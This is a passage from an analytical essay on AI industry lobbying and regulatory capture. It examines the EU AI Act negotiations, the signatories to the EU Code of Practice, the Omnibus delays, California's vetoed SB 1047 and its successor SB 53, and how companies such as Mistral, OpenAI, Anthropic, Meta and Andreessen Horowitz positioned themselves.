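All these companies had plenty of access. The campaign group's count, published in November 2023, found that senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI so far that year. Industry and trade associations attended 84, civil society groups 12 and academics one. Such counts measure access, not influence, and the records are incomplete because most members of Parliament can choose whether to report their meetings.

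Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a commentary by a self-described member of the AI safety community, notes that groups concerned with catastrophic risk and groups concerned with present harms such as discrimination both supported the Act. These groups were the "Baptists", who support regulation on principle. The companies that were supposed to be the "bootleggers", who support it because they profit from it, spent most of their effort trying to reduce the regulation.

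### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

Two challengers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, mounted the opposition that nearly stopped the foundation-model rules. Mistral started in Paris in spring 2023 and raised €105 million within about four weeks, with fewer than two dozen employees. Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had funding from the large German companies SAP and Bosch. Both argued that the law should regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves.

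Mistral and Aleph Alpha had unusual access for firms of their size. Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, he said "we need more regulation". A year later he wrote that the foundation-model rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped start an open letter against the rules that 150 European companies signed. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's ethics authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues, and French senators criticised his conflict of interest. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023.

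On 9 November the French, German and Italian governments opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Ten days later Euractiv (2023) described a paper in which the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets about their models, including the results of studies on bias, Agence Europe reported. Under this proposal, the Act would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it, Fortune (2023) explained. The governments wanted to help their own companies, but OpenAI would have benefited too.

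They got only part of this, because the December deal made the duties binding for every provider and added safety duties for models above the threshold. Even so, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said that a lot of work in the final stage had improved it. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two startups and the large American companies had captured the process, and that only transparency rules remained for most models. The point about transparency rules is accurate, but the incumbents were building the largest models, which carried the heavier duties.

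Mistral's opposition gives the entry-barrier charge some support, because a small company with no market to defend said the rules would keep it out. It had reason to worry, since economists have found that the EU's privacy law increased concentration in some markets. But the charge also depends on incumbents wanting the rules, and in Brussels they were mostly on Mistral's side. Lawmakers also responded to the challengers, addressing much of Mistral's complaint by applying the heavy duties only above a threshold that Mistral did not have to worry about at the time.

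The case also shows that corrosive capture does not require an incumbent. A startup that a government regards as a national champion may get more from that government than Google can, because ministers see its success as their own. Mistral had as much reason as Google to want fewer duties, and it had closer ties to the French government. Opposition from small firms is therefore weak evidence that a rule is bad for the public.

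In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models on its cloud service. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been preparing the deal while Mistral was lobbying on the Act. He reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed lobbying by Microsoft, Google and others fade towards the end, when Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The Commission said it would look at the partnership, but under competition law.

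The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and Microsoft's €15 million was small compared with what Mistral had raised in its first weeks. A message or draft contract from the autumn of 2023 could show that the companies were negotiating then, but it wouldn't show whether Mistral changed its position for Microsoft's sake, since Cédric O was already attacking the foundation-model rules months before the deal.

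### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risk but doesn't specify how. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out a method in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show this by other means (European Commission, *General FAQ*). In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

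| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Cohere and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Twenty-six companies were on the first list of signatories to the European Commission's AI Code, on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list the Commission maintains does not include the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the Code's other two chapters harmful.

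xAI's choice is interesting because it accepted the chapter written for the most advanced models and rejected the ones that apply to every provider. For that company, at least, safety duties were easier to live with than rules about the data it trains on. Mistral, which had fought binding rules on models two years earlier, signed all three chapters.

Signing the Code is weak evidence of whether a company wanted the Act, because the Act binds it either way and signing makes supervision easier. The companies had also helped to shape the Code they signed. Thirteen experts drafted it, with comments from about 1,000 participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, claimed that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules for advanced AI, as Euronews (2025) reported. The US government's mission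 to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta's chief lobbyist had warned early that year that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. Google eventually signed, but Meta did not. A threat not to sign is useful to a company while the Code is still being drafted, because it would embarrass the Commission if the largest developers rejected a voluntary code.

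### The Omnibus delays

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a package called the Omnibus. The final version postponed the duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The final version also added bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

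Much of the public pressure for delay came from European industry. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blamed American companies more. Their analysis, summarised by the Business and Human Rights Centre, claimed that the wider package of changes to EU digital law resulted largely from lobbying by large technology companies, and that the Commission had adopted the companies' main messages. The Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and several trade associations to respond. The overlap in messages is modest evidence of influence, since European governments and manufacturers were making similar arguments about competitiveness. It also doesn't distinguish one company's demands from another's.

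The delay fits the corrosive pattern, because companies asked for later dates and got them. But the companies that gain most build or use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring, and they include banks, manufacturers and small software firms as well as the incumbents. The Omnibus left the safety duties on the most capable models in force. In 2022 Google and Microsoft wanted the law to bind deployers and spare the developers of general-purpose models. Until December 2027 the law does nearly the opposite, since those developers have enforceable duties while the duties of most high-risk deployers have not yet taken effect.

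### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure how companies influence AI rules in Europe and elsewhere. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to "ethics washing", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

They sampled 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool of 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum, and used these to check the list. The other 75 came from Reuters, from periods around four events: the final negotiations on the AI Act, and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. (A summary by the team says all 100 sampled articles came from around these events, but the paper says this only of the Reuters articles.) Two people coded each article separately, then compared labels and settled differences by discussion.

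The most common group of mechanisms was influence over public debate and knowledge. The second was "elusion of law", the paper's term for a group that consisted mainly of ignoring or misreading existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The coders also recorded arguments against regulation. The most frequent included the claim that regulation stifles innovation (16 of the 100 articles), complaints about red tape (15) and appeals to the national interest.

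These counts depend heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' pool but in 3% of those from Reuters. Companies were sending governments their own drafts of the law during the AI Act negotiations, so the low Reuters figure is not evidence that lobbying was rare. Much of it happened in private, and reporters may not have learned of it. Copyright lawsuits are public once filed, which may help explain why lawbreaking ranked so high.

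At first, the coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. Discussion can correct careless mistakes but can also hide how much judgment the labels require. For instance, one coder classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of government, but the team later dropped the label because no one had made an explicit threat.

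A study of this kind can show which tactics journalists report and which arguments accompany them, but not that a tactic changed a law. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not address cause and effect. The study also cannot show that the resulting law was worse for the public, which the definition of capture that Wei and colleagues use requires. A minister who says that a rule would slow innovation may be repeating an industry slogan or may be right about that rule.

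The list is the larger problem for the dispute between the two capture charges, because none of its 27 mechanisms describes a company that seeks a strict law to burden its rivals, although the broad label for lobbying could include one. A researcher using the list would find plenty of companies resisting rules and could easily miss an incumbent asking for them. The OpenAI white paper and Microsoft's request to delete the independent experts are better evidence, because in each case a named company told lawmakers which words it wanted removed.

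## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. Both houses of the California legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Altman's licensing proposal had never become a bill, but companies had more than six months to respond to the text of SB 1047, and several objected in letters.

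### What the bill required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California State Legislature, 2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify.

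SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harms" and when it would order a shutdown. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing what would be a crime if a person did it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with limited redactions, and show the attorney general the full version on request. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause a critical harm.

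From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would have had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have barred developers from punishing their employees, or those of their contractors, for warning the attorney general or the labor commissioner about critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

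The attorney general could sue over any violation. If the violation had caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages. The attorney general's main remedy for a violation that had not yet hurt anyone was a court order.

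Another clause would have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers in exchange for access to a model. Large developers would have lost the easiest way to pass the law's risks on to startups that used their models.

### Who supported it and who fought it

Several companies stated their positions in letters. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) to Wiener on 2 August, and OpenAI (2024) to Wiener on 21 August. Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters expressing concerns, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, an incubator that funds startups, all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. For most other organisations, the best record is the list in the committee's June analysis.

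| Who | Position on record | Form it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Letter |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Registered position, letter |
| Meta | "Concerns" | Registered position, letter |
| Microsoft | None in the June list | – |
| Anthropic | Support if amended (July); benefits "likely outweigh" costs (August) | Letters |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its chief executive, endorsed the bill | Public statement |
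| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Letter |
| Y Combinator | Critical | Registered lobbyists |
| Trade associations | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and others opposed; BSA opposed unless amended | June list |
| Unions | Service Employees International Union California in support | June list |
| AI safety groups | Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice co-sponsored the bill | June list |
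| Academic groups | AI safety student groups at Harvard and MIT in support | June list |
| Laboratory employees | Two former OpenAI employees criticised OpenAI's opposition | Public statement |

No frontier developer appears by name in the June list, although their trade associations do. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Amazon, Google and Meta, registered opposition, while Meta itself registered only "concerns". BSA, the association that Microsoft created, asked for amendments, but that doesn't show what Microsoft wanted. The list is a poor guide to who had a stake in the bill, since the opponents included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association.

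Small companies were on both sides. Elicit, a startup that makes an AI research assistant, registered support for the bill, as did two venture funds, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures. The National Federation of Independent Business registered opposition. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill in the name of "Little Tech", the startups they invest in, but not all startups agreed with them.

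SB 1047, which had passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1, gave the incumbents a chance to support a binding rule if they wanted a barrier against smaller rivals. OpenAI opposed it, in a letter sent after the legislature had softened the bill. It mainly argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI because the technology affects national security and American competitiveness. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He exaggerated slightly, because OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing safety protocols against weapons risks. But no amendment could have met that objection, since it applies to any state law on the subject.

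A preference for federal law can be sincere. OpenAI had asked the US Senate for a federal licence in 2023, and one national rule is easier to follow than fifty. Yet the measures that it told Wiener it supported were voluntary commitments, a presidential order, and bills to back a federal safety institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. As the letter describes them, none of the three bills would have required OpenAI to test a model. Wiener told the journalist Garrison Lovely that telephone and cable companies had fought his net neutrality bill with the same argument while making it impossible for Congress to act. (His account appears in an article by Lovely, in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, which openly favours SB 1047.)

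Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed. The first to sign was Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley. Lovely reported that she had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology companies and venture capital. The donations don't show that she changed her view for money, since many of her constituents work in the industry. OpenAI quoted her at length, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her in its own letter to Newsom, so he heard the industry's case partly as the opinion of elected members of his own party.

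Musk was the only head of a frontier developer who clearly endorsed the bill, which could support the charge that large firms back regulation to keep out smaller ones. But xAI was a latecomer and had more to gain from slowing OpenAI than from keeping out smaller firms. Musk's endorsement was also consistent with his signing of the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

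### What the legislature changed

The committee that examined the bill in June rewrote much of it. The legislature made most of the changes below in August, as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

| Subject | Committee text, June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | An existing state agency and a nine-member board |
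| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| Statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no mention of perjury |
| Audit | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before release | From 2026, an audit every year |
| Fine-tuned models covered | Above 3 × 10^25 operations | Above the same figure and $10 million |
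| Prices | Public, uniform prices for models and computing power | No rule |
| Deletion of a model | Named as a possible court order | Not named |

The June text came closer to a licence than its supporters admitted. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model, though the committee wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". A newcomer would have had to wait for its certificate, and might not have got one. The final text dropped this requirement, which was the part of the bill most likely to hold up competitors. The audit became an annual check on compliance, and a developer would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations.

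At least one of the opponents' objections made the bill stricter. An earlier version had let developers exempt themselves by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could know this before the model existed. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have had to follow the rules.

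### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic wrote in July that it did not support the bill as it stood but would support it if the legislature made all the changes in its letter. It proposed replacing most enforcement before a catastrophe with liability afterwards. A developer would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about whether it followed it, but the state would not decide what the plan contained. If a catastrophe occurred and a poor plan had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

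In the letter, Anthropic defended this by contrasting AI models with laptops. It argued that a court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse. The California Chamber of Commerce took the opposite view, that liability should rest with the user who intends the harm. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* said the whole debate turned on whether to blame the AI or the person who used it.

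Anthropic got much of what it wanted. The legislature removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and the pricing rules from the bill, and limited the large penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. It also directed courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. But it kept the identity checks for buyers of computing power, the protection for contractors' employees, the requirements for what a safety plan must contain, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

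Lovely repeats a claim by the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen that Anthropic had also asked to make audits optional. The letter's detailed list of changes doesn't mention audits. But it proposed limiting early enforcement to the duties to publish a plan, follow it and tell the truth about it, which would have left the state little means of enforcing an audit duty.

In its second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Its remaining worries included the state's power to set binding rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. The letter was friendlier than any other large developer's, but in it Anthropic neither endorsed the bill nor asked Newsom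 to sign it.

Some of the amendments clearly improved the bill. The $10 million test for fine-tuning gave small companies a figure they could check against their own accounts. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, called the new version "very reasonable", and the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin said that the amendments further addressed his two main concerns. The final text was also stricter in two respects. Audits began two years earlier and, as Lovely notes, the attorney general could seek court orders in more situations.

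The change to penalties weakened the bill, though Anthropic had a serious argument for it. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy, and found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. A state agency with no experience of building models could easily write worse rules. But the change would have let a developer who doubted the danger do little about it until something went wrong. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, writing that honest sceptics could "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril. Cohen found the line "jaw-dropping", which is understandable, because other people would have been at risk too. A $10 million penalty is also small compared with $500 million in damage, so the deterrent would have depended on whether victims could win damages and the developer could pay them.

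Anthropic's requests mostly fit the corrosive pattern, not the entry-barrier one. It wanted the state to be able to raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and it wanted the bill to cover fewer fine-tuned models. Both changes would have freed smaller developers from the bill's requirements.

The pricing rules are an exception. They would have required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and barred "noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or access. Anthropic asked the legislature to delete them, arguing correctly that they had nothing to do with catastrophe, and also that they might have unintended effects on the market. But these rules were the bill's most direct protection for small customers against large suppliers, and Anthropic was one of those suppliers.

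Anthropic also stood to gain an advantage over some of its larger competitors. It told Newsom that the safety plans the bill required resembled those that it, Google and OpenAI already had, and that some companies had none. Requiring such plans would have raised some rivals' costs more than Anthropic's. But those rivals would also have been firms able to spend $100 million on training, and the public could benefit from the same requirement.

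### Prison, startups and open models

Opponents claimed that the bill could send developers to prison. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that it would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on startups and their founders". The claim had some basis at the time, because the bill then required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires a wilful falsehood, so an officer who honestly misjudged a risk would not have committed it. The firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about this, but replied that officers would have to swear to guesses, such as the size of the harm a model might reasonably cause, and might fear prosecution for leaving out some remote disaster. That was a fair criticism of the drafting, and the August amendments addressed it by removing the perjury clause. The final bill's own penalties were all civil.

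The firm also claimed that the bill would bind startups. Wiener had answered that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz called this threshold "largely meaningless", because several startups it had funded had raised more than $100 million. It also argued that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of a "covered model derivative" set no minimum cost.

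The second argument misreads the bill. The safety duties fell on a "developer", which both the June and final texts defined as someone who trains a covered model or fine-tunes one above the threshold. The definition of derivatives made the original developer responsible for modified copies, and did not make a startup that modified them a developer.

The firm also used the wrong threshold when it warned that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4. That figure applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Those companies had trained their models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26. The firm predicted that advancing technology would soon bring many startups under the bill, just as export controls on the "supercomputers" of the 1990s would cover today's smartphones. Those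 controls counted only operations, whereas SB 1047 also set a cost threshold of $100 million, so cheaper computing would have taken models out of its scope.

Part of the argument holds. A startup that spent $100 million on computing power for one model would have been covered, and without a large legal department it would have had to pay outside lawyers. A court order against a large developer could also have cut off every startup that relied on its model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told the committee that lighter treatment for derivatives would push newcomers to build on the incumbents' models instead of training their own. This entry-barrier charge would have applied to newcomers aiming for the frontier, but there would have been few of them, and an annual audit is a modest extra cost for a company spending $100 million on computing.

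The third claim, that the bill would end the release of open-weight models, had the most substance. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that people had already downloaded it 20 million times. Many opponents feared that the shutdown requirement would force Meta to keep a switch for every copy. The June amendments limited the requirement to derivatives that the developer controlled, and the final text applied the same limit to the models themselves. The requirement therefore did not cover downloaded copies, and the committee assured the open-source community that these copies would contain no "immutable kill switch".

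The harder problem was the duty to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause a critical harm. A company cannot monitor or withdraw a model once it has published the weights, and others can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Anthropic's argument about the laptop is weakest here, because training a model to refuse achieves little if someone else can train the refusal out. Anthropic kept its weights private, so it could have fulfilled the duty more easily than Meta.

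The committee that defended the bill admitted this difficulty. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power used to train it. The committee compared that threshold with a leaked and possibly unreliable account of GPT-4's training, which put it at 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads). OpenAI said a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data. The committee wrote of the developer's task that "it is not clear that this is possible", and left a future regulator to adjust the threshold.

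The August text may have eased the problem by accident. The legislature added the $10 million cost test to the definitions of both covered models and derivatives. Taken literally, the new definition of derivatives excluded any copy that someone fine-tuned for less than $10 million. This looks like a drafting mistake, since people usually remove safeguards through cheap fine-tuning. A developer might still have been liable if its original model had "materially enabled" the harm.

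The bill did not ban open release, and in 2024 it would not have covered any open model then available. Its test was whether the risk was unreasonable, and it excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. But a cautious lawyer at Meta could still have advised the company not to publish its first model above the threshold. The best reply for startups that build on open models is that the law, though it gave them no duties, could in this way have taken away a free alternative to OpenAI's and Google's products. The startups would then have had to pay those companies or use older models, which would have favoured the developers of closed models. OpenAI and Google fought the bill despite this possible advantage, so the law would have harmed competition without capture, as in Peltzman's example of drug testing.

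Meta also seems to have had concerns beyond open models. Kevin McKinley, who worked on state policy for the company, called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", and Meta warned in its letter to Wiener that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development in general.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive. He did not mention prison, startups or open models.

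Newsom rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments: that there was no problem to solve, and that California should leave the matter to Washington. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. OpenAI's letter had relied almost entirely on the argument for leaving regulation to Washington.

Newsom's main objection contradicts the entry-barrier charge. Andreessen Horowitz had told Wiener that the bill would cover too many small companies, but Newsom vetoed it partly because it covered too few. If the legislature had taken his objection literally and extended the same duties to small developers, it would have created the barrier the investors said they feared. The exemption below $100 million was the bill's main safeguard against that.

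His point about danger was partly right. From 2027, a regulator could have lowered the number of operations at which the bill applied, but a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would still have been exempt. A second test for small, dangerous models could have addressed that gap, which was hardly a reason to leave the largest models without any rules. His preference for regulating particular uses resembles what Google and Microsoft had told the EU about general-purpose models, and IBM's Christina Montgomery had also argued for it in the Senate, but many people hold the view without being paid to.

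The veto gave the companies that opposed the bill what they wanted. It spared the incumbents audits, liability and a possible court order, though it left them no better off than under existing law. That outcome fits corrosive capture if the bill would have protected the public and lobbying caused the veto. The industry did lobby against the bill, and Lovely wrote in August that it was counting on a veto, which the legislature had not overridden since 1979. But the reasons in Newsom's veto message differ so much from the companies' that the message cannot show whether they persuaded him. Records of his meetings with them or drafts of the message could. Newsom promised in the message to keep working with the legislature, and a year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the bill.

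## The transparency laws: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In January 2025, just over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener introduced a smaller bill, Senate Bill 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to replace most of its text. Both laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, with fines for those that don't. Neither law sets a safety standard that models must meet.

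### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" ones, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for handling catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis published before the final votes. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe the company's danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and security for its model weights.

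When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, which it can include in the model's system card, a document that several of these companies already published with each new model. A frontier developer with less revenue has to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses. Every three months, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on safety if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation.

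SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's shutdown capability, yearly outside audits, ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and identity checks on large cloud customers.

SB 53 makes a company's own safety promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its safety framework, or makes a false statement about following it, can be fined up to $1 million. But the law doesn't set how strict the framework must be, and a developer may weaken it at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company that promises little therefore runs less legal risk than one that makes precise commitments. The fine is also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

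### What the legislature took out

An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter. The committee listed the amendments of 5 September 2025 and explained that the legislature had made them "to address opposition concerns". The most important were these:

- The bill no longer required independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
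- The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers. The state's technology department may only recommend changes to the legislature.
- Contractors, including outside testers and auditors, lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm.

The last change matters because, under the final definition, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered the theft of its most dangerous model would have no duty under that clause to tell the state until someone was hurt, when a warning would be least useful.

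This is unusually direct evidence of corrosive capture, because a legislative committee attributed the cuts to the bill's opponents. San Francisco Public Press also reported that Wiener softened the bill after technology lobbyists complained about its constraints. However, the committee did not say which opponent had asked for which change, and removing a duty is capture only if the duty would have served the public. There is independent support for thinking that the audit duty would have. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend rules for frontier models. Their report emphasised independent evaluation, and the committee acknowledged that the audit clause was in line with it.

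The higher revenue threshold does not fit the charge that large firms use regulation to keep competitors out. It exempted companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from most of the bill, and those are the competitors an incumbent would most want to burden.

The trade associations still opposed the bill after the amendments. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for a 60-day period for companies to correct a violation before any penalty, more time to investigate incidents, less frequent reports on internal models and no special whistleblower rules for AI. The legislature passed the September text without these changes. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

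The associations also objected that the bill focused on large developers and left out small ones whose models might be just as dangerous, and they gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The entry-barrier theory predicts that incumbents will ask for laws to cover smaller rivals, and this is the clearest such request in the record of SB 53. But the associations had a respectable source for the objection, since Newsom's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. They may also have had a tactical reason, because repeating Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 gave him grounds for another veto. The same letter asked for fewer duties and lighter penalties, so the objection looks more like an attempt to stop or weaken the bill than to use it against competitors.

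### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments and before the final votes. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it preferred federal rules, but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In its letter to the legislature, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and for sparing smaller companies.

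SB 53 resembles half of what Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047. It requires companies to publish a safety plan, but it does not make them share liability for a catastrophe that a poor plan helped to cause, so anyone harmed would have to rely on existing law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which required less of it than its own proposal would have.

No other frontier developer appears by name on the committee's September list of supporters and opponents. In August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI signed the EU Code and already worked with the federal testing centre, so under this proposal it might have had nothing further to do. The legislature granted a small part of the request by allowing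 the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports made under a federal rule, provided the rule is at least as strict as California's. The final text doesn't extend this to the framework or to the EU Code. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmony with federal rules.

After the legislature voted, Meta said that SB 53 left room for improvement but was a step in the right direction. After the signing, it called the law a positive step towards balanced regulation. Meta gave up nothing by making either statement, since the outcome was settled or nearly so, and a trade association that represents Meta had opposed the bill to the end.

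Andreessen Horowitz continued to criticize SB 53. While the bill was pending, the firm's lawyers and policy staff argued that state laws like it might violate the US Constitution's limits on regulating interstate commerce. When Newsom signed it, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, granted that some provisions took account of startups but said that regulating how companies develop AI could still squeeze startups out and entrench the largest firms. The firm was repeating an old argument against a much milder law. A startup that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53, and one that has trained such a model but earns less than $500 million has only light ones. McCune's other worry, that more states would pass their own laws, was better founded, because New York soon did.

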